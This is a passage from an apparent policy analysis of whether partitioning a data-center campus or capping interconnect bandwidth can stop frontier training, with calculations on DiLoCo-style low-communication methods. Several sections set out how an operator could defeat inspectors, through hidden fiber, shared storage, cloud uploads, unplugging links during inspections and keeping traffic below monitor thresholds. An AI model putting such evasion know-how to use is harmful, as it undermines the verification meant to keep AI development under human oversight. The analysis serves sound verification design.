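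Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for this network, some of it new and some acquired years earlier and repurposed. Inspectors on a partitioned campus would therefore have to look for unused fiber as well as working links.

### Google's training across sites

Google has trained its main models across several data centers since the first Gemini. Its own AI chips, called TPUs, come in pods of thousands with fast links inside each pod. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the largest of the first models trained on pods in several data centers. Google kept each copy of the model inside one pod, so only the data exchanged between copies travelled between pods.

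*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes the same method with pods of 8,960 chips, again in several data centers and with an exchange at every step. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and the team attributes the rest to recovery from hardware failures. The run was small compared with the reference campus. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2 to 20 pods and 20 to 200 megawatts, and suspects that the pods were in two to four neighboring buildings.

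Google's current network is much larger. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a fabric that links 134,000 chips and can carry 47 Pbit/s between two equal halves of them. Google Cloud advertises training clusters of more than a million chips across multiple sites.

Jupiter, rather than the Virgo fabric, links those sites. It is an older general-purpose network that also gives the chips access to storage. Even if an inspector watched a crew remove every Virgo cable between two halls, a working training network could remain between them.

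### Paths outside the training fabric

Most AI data centers have a similar second network, called the front end. Operators use it to load training data, save checkpoints (copies of a model's state, for restarting after a failure) and connect the chips to ordinary servers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's pods reach storage this way, through the ordinary processors that control the AI chips.

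The front end has carried gradients outside Google too. In 2024, Patel and Nishball wrote that one major company was joining separate islands of GPUs over it, because it cost less and could use existing cables between buildings. A reference hall has 9,180 trays of GPUs, and if each had a front-end connection of just 100 Gbit/s, together they could send 918 Tbit/s. The switches above the trays would determine how much of that could leave the hall.

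Meta already uses a second path to move entire models. When a replica fails and restarts, it copies the model's current state from healthy replicas. Salpekar and colleagues send this copy through the servers' ordinary memory and over the web protocol HTTP to keep it off the GPUs' fast network. The copy usually finishes within one training step of about 20 seconds. By Patel and Nishball's figures, a model's parameters and optimizer state take up about 6 bytes per parameter, or 30 terabytes for a model with 5 trillion parameters. Its gradient, at 2 bytes per parameter, takes up 10 terabytes. A network that can deliver the copy in 20 seconds could therefore also deliver the gradient, although some of Meta's copies may never leave the building.

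Two halls with no direct link can still exchange gradients if both can reach the same storage system, because one can write its gradient to a file and the other can read it. Each hall in a partition therefore needs its own storage. This is not hard to provide for a hall that trains only on text, since a batch of 1.1 billion tokens at 4 bytes each takes up 4.4 gigabytes, but video needs far more space.

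Management networks let staff monitor machines, configure switches and start jobs. They are slower, but their traffic is not negligible. Meta's diagnostic tool collects tracing data, typically less than a megabyte, from each GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. At that rate, monitoring a reference hall could take up to about 60 Gbit/s, so a central monitoring room for ten halls would need a connection that an inspector might otherwise find suspicious.

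If the halls serve customers, they must keep their internet connection. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary 10 Gbit/s business connection could send the gradient of a 560-million-parameter model in one second. For a 5-trillion-parameter model, the same connection would need more than two hours per exchange. But a hall that serves millions of users may have a much faster connection.

### How much data one training step sends

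In synchronous training, only gradients have to pass between halls, because each hall can hold a complete model. According to Microsoft, an NVL72 rack has about 14 terabytes of memory, so three racks could store the 30 terabytes of the model above. Training it at a useful speed takes many more.

The number of replicas in a hall doesn't affect the traffic between halls, because each hall can add up its replicas' gradients over its internal fabric and then send only the total.

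Suppose a model has *N* parameters, and the halls send each number in the gradient as *b* bits. Two halls can add their gradients in two stages:

1. Each hall sends half of its gradient to the other, which adds it to its own. Each direction carries *N* × *b* / 2 bits.
2. Each hall now has the finished sum for one half of the parameters, and sends it to the other. Each direction carries another *N* × *b* / 2 bits.

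The traffic per step in each direction is therefore *N* × *b*. For 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits, this comes to

5 × 10¹² × 16 = 8 × 10¹³ bits, or 80 terabits.

More halls can do the same in a ring. With *D* halls, each divides its gradient into *D* parts. In every round, each hall passes one part to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on in the next round. After *D* − 1 rounds, each hall has the finished sum for one part, and another *D* − 1 rounds distribute these sums to all the halls. Each hall sends *N* × *b* / *D* bits per round, so in total it sends

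2(*D* − 1)/*D* × *N* × *b*.

The correction factor is 1 for two halls, 1.8 for ten, and always below 2. In the example, each of ten halls would send 144 terabits per step. If the halls send half the data clockwise and half counterclockwise, as in Epoch AI's design, each direction of a link carries 72 terabits. This is slightly less than between two halls, so *N* × *b* is a good estimate of the traffic on one link for any number of halls.

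The bandwidth the halls need depends on how much time they have to send the gradient. They can start sending before they finish computing, because the gradient for the last layers of the model is ready first. If sending lasts the whole 5-second step, 80 terabits need 16 Tbit/s. That is a lower bound, since the halls have nothing to send at the start of a step. If the halls send only after they finish computing, the GPUs sit idle during the exchange. If the owner accepts a 5% delay, the halls then have a quarter of a second and need 320 Tbit/s.

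| Parameters | Time per step | Data per exchange | Bandwidth with full overlap | Bandwidth to finish in 5% of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 20 s | 80 Tbit | 4 Tbit/s (5 links) | 80 Tbit/s (100 links) |
| 5 trillion | 5 s | 80 Tbit | 16 Tbit/s (20 links) | 320 Tbit/s (400 links) |
| 5 trillion | 1 s | 80 Tbit | 80 Tbit/s (100 links) | 1,600 Tbit/s (2,000 links) |
| 100 trillion | 5 s | 1,600 Tbit | 320 Tbit/s (400 links) | 6,400 Tbit/s (8,000 links) |

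The links in the table run at 800 Gbit/s, and a reference hall would have about 4,100 of them. In the main example, with 5 trillion parameters and 5-second steps, training needs between 0.5% and 10% of that capacity. If the halls used all the links at once, they could finish the exchange in about 25 milliseconds. Only the model with 100 trillion parameters could exceed the capacity, and then only if the owner did not overlap the exchange with computing. (Microsoft does say it designed Fairwater for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.)

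Meta's training run on 98,000 GPUs allows a rough check against real hardware. Salpekar and colleagues spread 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each over four buildings and trained a model with "several trillion parameters". If the model had three trillion, each GPU had to send about 1.3 gigabytes around the ring per step. In separate tests between zones of the network, GPUs exchanged gradients at 40 gigabytes per second or more. At that speed, the exchange would take 0.03 seconds of a step that lasted about 20 seconds. It would take roughly 0.1 seconds if all the GPUs sent at once and the oversubscribed links slowed them down.

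### How much of the network a partition must remove

Ordinary training uses so little of the capacity that a partition that removes most of the links may not affect it. An owner could disconnect 99% of a hall's links and keep 41, twice as many as the main example needs with full overlap. One switch of the kind Meta uses, with 64 ports of 800 Gbit/s, could handle all 41.

The fiber could be even less conspicuous. Epoch AI assumes equipment that sends 64 channels of light, each at a different wavelength and carrying 800 Gbit/s, through one pair of fibers. A single pair then carries 51 Tbit/s, over three times the 16 Tbit/s in the example. Seven pairs could carry 320 Tbit/s, and a standard cable contains 144 pairs.

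Reducing the bandwidth further eventually makes a joint run pointless. At 1.6 Tbit/s, or two links, exchanging 80 terabits takes 50 seconds. Each step then takes ten times as long as it should, so ten halls together process text no faster than one hall alone. A limit on ordinary training therefore has to be around two links between neighboring halls, out of the thousands each hall started with.

The legal limits on bandwidth are well below this level if they apply to the total. At the 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's draft treaty, one exchange would take 53 minutes. At the 100 Gbit/s in Executive Order 14110 it would take 13 minutes. (Low-communication training can work over far slower connections, so stopping ordinary training is only the minimum that a limit has to achieve.)

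### Why distance does not help

Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt scenario suggests that an agreement would do little to strengthen a partition by requiring more distance between halls. In that scenario, 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber train a model with 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about 5 seconds.

The formula *N* × *b* gives 1.15 petabits for each exchange. To finish in 5% of a step, or 250 milliseconds, the sites would need at least 4.6 Pbit/s. Epoch AI chooses 6 Pbit/s, so the transfer takes about 190 milliseconds, which leaves time for the delay in the fiber. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so 4,800 kilometers add 24 milliseconds. The total is roughly 220 milliseconds, within the target. Of the network's $410 million cost, $290 million is for fiber and its installation and $120 million is for switches.

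Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia has tested long-distance training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Long links do cause a congestion problem that Epoch AI's calculation leaves out. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the switch at the destination runs out of memory and drops packets when gradients arrive from a distant site just as the local GPUs send each other a burst of data. The sender learns of the loss only milliseconds later. In one simulation with a delay of 5 milliseconds each way, the switch dropped about 91% of a transfer, which then took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8.

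The effect on training as a whole was smaller. When Scazzariello and colleagues added memory to catch the dropped packets, a full training step became at most about 5% faster. Congestion of this kind therefore slows training but does not prevent it.

Halls on one campus hardly have this problem. A 400 Gbit/s link with a delay of 5 milliseconds needs 500 megabytes of switch memory, and by the same calculation a one-kilometer link at the same speed needs half a megabyte. Transceivers for such distances are also routine, and Meta (2025) reports widely deploying modules with a range of 3 kilometers. Moving the halls to ten different states would make the links more expensive and slightly less efficient, but the owner could still train one model across them.

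## Can separated halls still train one model over a slow link?

With the methods published so far, two halls could probably train a 5-trillion-parameter model together over one 400 Gbit/s link, and perhaps over an ordinary business internet connection. In ordinary training, the halls exchange gradients at every step, which takes many terabits per second, so an inspector could stop it by leaving only a link or two between them. In low-communication training, each hall trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before the halls merge their changes. The main uncertainty is whether results from much smaller models carry over to a model with 5 trillion parameters.

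### How DiLoCo merges separately trained copies

Most of these methods descend from DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. On the reference campus it would work as follows:

1. All ten halls start with the same parameters, *w*.
2. Each hall trains its copy for *H* steps on its own share of the text. Inside the hall this is ordinary synchronous training, and nothing passes between halls.
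3. Each hall subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with. The ten halls get ten different results, Δ₁ to Δ₁₀.
4. The halls exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimizer, the "outer" one, uses the average to update the shared parameters. Every hall copies the result and starts again at step 2.

In its simplest form, the outer update is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10.

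This is the ordinary training formula with the differences in place of the gradients. Like a gradient, a difference has one number per parameter, so one merge takes about as much traffic as one ordinary exchange. The saving comes from merging only once every *H* steps.

If η is 1, the formula averages the ten models. Douillard and colleagues got better results from an outer optimizer with momentum, which adds part of the earlier updates to each new one. Averaging works because the copies have drifted only slightly apart since the last merge, and the average gets worse if they train alone for too long.

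In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues took a model with 150 million parameters that had already trained for 24,000 steps. They then trained eight replicas of it for 64,000 more steps, merging them every 500 steps. Each replica saw a different kind of text, which should make merging harder. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same amount of text and computation reached 15.30 and used 500 times as much communication. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

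### Sending the model in fragments

Plain DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends it in bursts. At each merge, the halls send a number for every parameter at once, and the GPUs sit idle until the exchange finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes the method in three ways.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and merges each fragment across the replicas at a different time. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, for example, one merges at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and blend in the merged version when it arrives. They send each number as 4 bits, and the paper reports no loss of quality from this in models of up to about a billion parameters.

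The streaming method produces a small, fairly steady flow of data. Douillard and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth would keep the chips computing 95% of the time for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. The streaming method needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s, while ordinary training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively. The streaming method's requirement hardly grew with model size because larger models also took longer over each step, which left more time to send data.

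These methods need extra memory because each replica also stores the last shared parameters and the state of the outer optimizer. By default, this adds two-thirds to the memory that ordinary training needs. The streaming version can keep most of the extra data in the servers' main memory, so GPUs training a 100-billion-parameter model hold only about 2% more, which a reference hall could easily accommodate.

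### Training without waiting for slow halls

In both versions, all replicas merge at the same step, so one broken or slow replica delays the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, April 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace. A separate program, the syncer, collects one fragment at a time from the learners that are ready, merges their versions and sends the result back. It can proceed with a single learner, but waits briefly for the others if there is time to spare. Learners that have processed more text since the last merge get more weight.

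Some details of this design would make a partition harder to inspect. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, so the operator could put it in an office building with no AI chips. The operator could also unplug a link before an inspection and plug it back in afterward, because the learners continue training while disconnected. After a long disconnection, a hall would have to copy the current parameters and optimizer state from another hall. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, that is about 30 terabytes, which takes ten minutes at 400 Gbit/s.

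The team compared training across eight learners to ordinary training, using versions of Google's Gemma 4 model. The learners merged each fragment every 24 steps. The table shows average scores on seven text benchmarks and seven image benchmarks.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, ordinary | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
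| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

On text, the two methods are within a point of each other in every run, and neither is consistently ahead. On images, Decoupled DiLoCo is slightly behind in the three short runs and catches up in the two long ones. The last two rows are more relevant because companies train their main models for a long time. The team got similar results with mixture-of-experts models of up to 3.8 billion active parameters, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

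The team used those comparisons to assess model quality. To test speed over real distances, it trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The run was about as fast as the same method with all eight learners in one data center. Ordinary training across the same sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the link speed as 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

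The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large ordinary run between sites would buy more bandwidth first. That objection matters less for a partition than for someone choosing a training method, because the partition's rules exist to keep the operator from getting more bandwidth.

Companies also have a reason to adopt the method without a compute cap. The team modeled clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 300,000 chips, slightly fewer than on the reference campus, ordinary training did useful work 80% of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. With eight learners, the figure was 96%. The failure rate is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, a campus owner might divide the campus into learners even with the whole fabric in place. A partition would then remove links the owner no longer depended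 on.

### How much bandwidth two halls would need

The team also simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across several sites. These are the bandwidths, in Gbit/s, needed to keep the chips busy 90% of the time.

| Sites | Time per step | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 s | 104 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 5 s | 21 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
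| 8 | 1 s | 183 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 5 s | 37 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

With two sites and one-second steps, Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needs about 1/240 of the bandwidth of ordinary training. Less bandwidth slows the run gradually. With a 0.15 Gbit/s link instead of a 0.43 Gbit/s one, the chips still compute half the time. An inspector therefore can't expect joint training to stop suddenly below a particular link speed.

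A simple formula gives the average traffic for other cases. Two halls that merge a model with *N* parameters every *H* steps, at *b* bits per number and *t* seconds per step, each have to send

*N* × *b* / (*H* × *t*) bits per second.

For the first row of the table, with 4-bit numbers and a merge every 24 steps, this comes to 0.83 Gbit/s, about twice the simulated figure. The difference may arise because the simulation allows each fragment two steps to arrive, so two fragments are in transit at once and share the link. A factor of two makes little difference to the conclusions here.

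For a model with 5 trillion parameters, one merge at 4 bits per parameter takes 5 × 10¹² × 4 = 2 × 10¹³ bits, or 20 terabits. With 5-second steps, the halls need the following average bandwidth. The figures for ten halls are 1.8 times as high, for the same reason as in ordinary training.

| Method | Bits per number | Time between exchanges | Two halls | Ten halls, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16 | 5 seconds | 16,000 Gbit/s | 28,800 Gbit/s |
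| Merging every 24 steps | 4 | 2 minutes | 167 Gbit/s | 300 Gbit/s |
| Merging every 500 steps | 4 | 42 minutes | 8 Gbit/s | 14 Gbit/s |

Either kind of merging fits on one 400 Gbit/s link, which has half the capacity of one of the hall's original 4,100 links. If the operator merged every 500 steps, it could do so without splitting the model into fragments or overlapping the exchange with training. The halls would stop for 50 seconds to exchange the full 20 terabits, then train for another 42 minutes, losing about 2% of their time. With a merge every 24 steps, the stops would take up almost 30% of the time, and the operator would need the streaming version.

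At 8 Gbit/s, the traffic would fit on a 10 Gbit/s business connection. But sending a full copy of the differences would then take almost the whole 42 minutes, so the operator would have to split the model into a few hundred fragments for each to arrive within a couple of steps, as in Google's tests.

The legal thresholds that came up earlier don't prevent this either. At the 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's draft treaty, the two halls could merge every 160 steps, and at the 100 Gbit/s in Executive Order 14110 they could merge every 40. (The draft treaty would still cover them on other grounds.)

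These estimates extrapolate far beyond the model sizes that researchers have tested. The traffic is simple to calculate, but how good the resulting model would be is an open question. The model in the example has about 400 times as many parameters as Google's 12-billion-parameter model, and the experiments with a merge every 500 steps used models of at most 400 million parameters. The 167 Gbit/s figure is the safer of the two because Google's comparisons used the same merge interval.

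### What the halls lose by merging less often

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured how DiLoCo's quality changes with model size and the number of replicas. The researchers trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, merging the replicas every 30 steps, and compared the loss (the prediction error after training) with that of ordinary training on the same amount of text.

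| Parameters | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More replicas make the result worse, but the penalty shrinks as the model grows. From these runs, Charles and colleagues predicted that DiLoCo with two replicas would beat ordinary training on larger models, and runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed it. Part of the advantage comes from the outer optimizer, which lowered the loss even with one replica, where it didn't reduce traffic. Ordinary training with the same optimizer added would still be slightly ahead. That hardly matters to an inspector, because an operator won't leave half its chips out of a run over a difference of a few tenths of a percent.

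A 1% difference in loss matters because reducing loss by 1% takes a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from Charles and colleagues to estimate that going from one node to eight reduces model quality as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. By the same rule, the factor for ten halls would be about 1.6, so the partitioned campus could train about as good a model as six halls with a full fabric between them. The owner would lose a significant amount of effective computation, but would still have about six times as much as a cap meant to limit them to one hall was supposed to allow.

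The estimate may be too pessimistic for a campus, since the penalty was still shrinking at the largest size in the table. Researchers are also working to reduce it. *MuLoCo* replaces the optimizer inside each replica with Muon, a newer one whose updates are more alike across replicas, and gets better models than DiLoCo at every size it covers. But the problem remains. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (July 2026) still treats lower-quality merges as the tradeoff for DiLoCo's savings. When the Decoupled DiLoCo team went from 8 to 16 learners on a 2-billion-parameter model, the text score stayed the same and the image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6.

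The strongest evidence against DiLoCo comes from *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). Acker, Becker and colleagues used nanochat, a small open-source program that builds a chatbot from scratch, to take a 550-million-parameter model through every stage of training, with eight workers that merged every 100 steps. After pretraining, the first and longest stage, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a combined benchmark, against 0.207 for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning, which turns the model into a chatbot, its performance had collapsed. It scored 0.016 on a combined chat benchmark, against 0.119 for the ordinary model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it got 25% of the answers right, no better than guessing, while the ordinary model got 33%.

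Acker and colleagues also tried switching to ordinary training after pretraining, but the model did no better. They concluded that the replicas had diverged in ways that later training could not repair. If that were generally true, partitioning would be more effective, because an operator could not get a useful product by pretraining a model across ten halls and then fine-tuning it inside one of them.

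Acker and colleagues report that their DiLoCo model ended pretraining with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the ordinary model's, but a gap that large probably isn't typical. With the same number of parameters and replicas, Charles and colleagues found a gap of 0.045. Charles and colleagues merged more often and used different text, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the larger gap suggests that Acker and colleagues' settings were a poor fit for the model.

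The Decoupled DiLoCo team similarly replies that its own 5-billion-parameter models, which had kept up with ordinary training through a trillion tokens, also kept up after fine-tuning. The DiLoCo model scored lower on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4), much higher in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and about the same on coding and multilingual questions. The experiment by Acker and colleagues shows that a careless run can use its whole budget on a bad model while its loss curve looks smooth, but an operator with $15 billion of racks can afford to tune the method on small models first.

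With ordinary error checks in place, occasional interruptions or a noisy line would be a nuisance at most, so an inspector could not count on them to spoil a joint run. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over imperfect long-distance fiber, using a very small test model with 22,000 parameters. Missing 2% of the merges had no clear effect, missing 10% raised the loss by about 2%, and missing about a quarter raised it by 7% to 16%, depending on how long each outage lasted. Random errors in the data did little harm, except in the scale factors shared by each block of 32 numbers, where a tiny error rate made training collapse. Error checks can protect against this. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the requirements further by keeping the replicas' parameters close rather than identical, with results that range from comparable to almost the same as DiLoCo's.

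It is less clear how far operators can compress the numbers. In the Decoupled DiLoCo team's tests, using 4 bits per number raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%. Reddy found that a 70-million-parameter language model tolerated even 1 bit, but tested only the early part of training, when large errors matter less. Neither result sets a lower limit on traffic, because operators can also leave out most of the numbers.

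### Public runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. The run was the largest public one of its kind when its developers described it in March 2026. Participants merged their copies of the model every 30 steps. At each merge, a participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 differences, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It kept the rest and added them to the next round, so that small changes were eventually sent. This reduced the traffic to about 0.22 bits per parameter, less than 1/18 of the 4-bit version.

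Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the upload limit as 110 Mbit/s. (At that speed, one participant's share of a merge would take over two minutes to send, so the actual connections were probably faster.)

With the same compression, each of two halls training the 5-trillion-parameter model would send 1.1 terabits per merge. Merging every 30 steps would require an average of about 7 Gbit/s, slightly less than merging every 500 steps with 4-bit numbers. An operator could therefore use a link as slow as a business connection without having the halls train separately for 42 minutes between merges. Covenant-72B is still about 70 times smaller than this model, but it is a much better precedent than a model with 400 million parameters.

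The resulting model was decent by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. But these scores, along with reasonably good results after fine-tuning, rule out the kind of collapse that Acker and colleagues saw.

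Other public runs have had mixed results. INTELLECT-1, whose participants synchronized every 100 steps, spent about 18% of its time on communication. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, and it scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Consilience was trained by exchanging compressed data at every step, so its low score is weak evidence about DiLoCo.

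In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent run, in which 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs. No contributor had room for a full replica, so the developers split the model into seven stages, and each contributor held only one. They compressed the data that passed between stages by a factor of about 100. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as an ordinary cluster of H100s. A reference hall can easily hold a complete model, so it doesn't need this technique, but compartments too small for a full model might.

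The next table compares these runs with the reference campus. The operation counts are estimates, calculated with the standard rule of thumb of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A hall is again assumed to train at 30% of its maximum speed.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time one reference hall would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 18 minutes |
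| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 hours |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.4 hours |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 8 minutes |

Epoch AI reviewed over 100 papers on low-communication training and considers it technically feasible at frontier scale. It expects public projects to stay behind the frontier this decade because they can't gather enough chips. Even Covenant-72B used only about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computation in public decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the public runs would catch up in five and a half years.

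Volunteers training a model over the internet have to cope with strangers who submit false results and machines that disconnect without warning. The owner of a partitioned campus avoids these problems because it already has 367,000 identical GPUs, a reliable power supply and staff who can be trusted to run the same software in every hall. Except for the size of the model, these methods would be easier to use on the campus than over the internet.

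The participants in Covenant-72B had no direct connections to each other. Each uploaded its compressed differences to a commercial cloud storage service, and the others downloaded them from there. Two halls that serve customers could do the same over their normal internet connections. An inspector who traced every cable would find no path between the halls on the campus. The inspector would find only that both halls send data to a cloud provider, as thousands of other businesses do.

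## How small must each compartment be, and how low the limit on its traffic?

Two halls could train one model over the internet connections they keep for their customers, so an interconnect limit has to leave enough bandwidth for customers' questions and the model's answers but too little for training. Low-communication training needs much more bandwidth than customers do when a compartment is one rack, but about the same amount when it is a hall of 510 racks, which leaves almost no room to set such a limit.

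### The original proposal

Scher and Thiergart worked out such a limit in detail. They took the idea of a fixed set of chips from RAND but moved the restriction from the chip to the network equipment, so that it could apply to chips already in use. The operator divides its chips into pods, small groups with fast links inside and one link to everything else. A special switch sets that link to one of two speeds, for example 400 Gbit/s or 1 Mbit/s, and normally keeps it at the slower one. Inspectors can check the switch on visits or by camera without seeing the model or the data.

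Their example uses Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, and pods of 128 H100 GPUs.

1. In ordinary training, each pod sends a gradient of about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, which is 131 gigabytes per second.
2. A pod that serves customers reads at most about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, it receives 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.
3. Low-communication training narrows the gap. If the pods merge their copies 100 times less often and compress the data by a factor of 100, they need only 13.1 megabytes per second.
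4. To make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, the limit has to be 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 Mbit/s. That still leaves room for the text.

An operator could also split the layers of one model among the pods, with each pod passing its intermediate results to the next. At 1 Mbit/s, this chain would process about 12 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, it would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

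Scher and Thiergart offer these numbers as an illustration. Loading Llama into a pod at 1 Mbit/s would take 75 days, so the operator would need to use the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods that generate images or video might not work at all under the limit. A hidden radio could get around it, since 500 Mbit/s, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, might be enough for a joint run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

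### A test on four GPUs

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried the idea on two machines, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by a 100 Gbit/s link. A small program on each machine counted the data that machine sent and received. Scher supervised the project, so it isn't an independent check of his proposal.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
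|---|---|
| Ordinary training, models of 3.7 and 8 billion parameters | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, 8 billion parameters, merging every 500 steps | Almost none, with bursts of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating one image every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |

Short videos needed less bandwidth than images because the GPUs took so long to make each video. A threshold of 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) therefore separated all the training from all the inference, except when a machine first loaded its model. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the threshold.

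This evader was easy to catch because basic DiLoCo sends everything at once. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B compressed their updates to about 0.22 bits per parameter. At that rate, one merge of the 8-billion-parameter model takes 220 megabytes. The two machines could spread this traffic evenly and merge nine times an hour without setting off either of the prototype's alarms, which trigger above 1 MB/s and 2 gigabytes an hour. A frontier model would be much harder to hide, because with 5 trillion parameters and the same compression, each merge is 137 gigabytes and takes 38 hours to send at 1 MB/s.

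Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's machines and the operator could change the readings. It takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could go undetected between readings until they added up to the hourly maximum. It monitors the main network card and the connections inside each machine but ignores management networks. The test did not include reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of a model. The test is good evidence that training and text inference produce very different amounts of traffic, at least on a few GPUs, but little evidence that an inspector could enforce a limit against a determined operator.

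The threshold would also have to rise for modern racks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each GPU in a 72-GPU rack processes up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, the rack needs 1.4 MB/s, which is more than their threshold and 11 times the limit in the Llama example.

### Pods too small to hold the model

A much looser limit might work if no pod can hold a full replica of the model. Lucid Computing, a company that develops this kind of verification, takes this approach in its 2026 design, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Each pod is one GB200 rack and may send and receive 1 Gbit/s, averaged over a minute.

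Lucid Computing based the limit of 1 Gbit/s, or 125 megabytes per second, on a rack that serves a 6-trillion-parameter model, its estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Such a rack could read up to 450,000 tokens per second and write about 100,000. Text at those rates would need 5 to 6 megabytes per second, including the usual packaging, and a load full of images might need 60. The limit is about twice the image figure, so customers shouldn't notice it.

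A 1 Gbit/s link is fast enough for some low-communication training methods, but they assume that each participant has a complete replica of the model. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times as many as the pods are meant to serve, would take 480 to 960 terabytes of memory per replica, at 8 to 16 bytes per parameter including the optimizer state. A rack has 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, so one replica would fill 36 to 71 racks. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between replicas, but here the traffic within a single replica would have to cross the slow links at every step.

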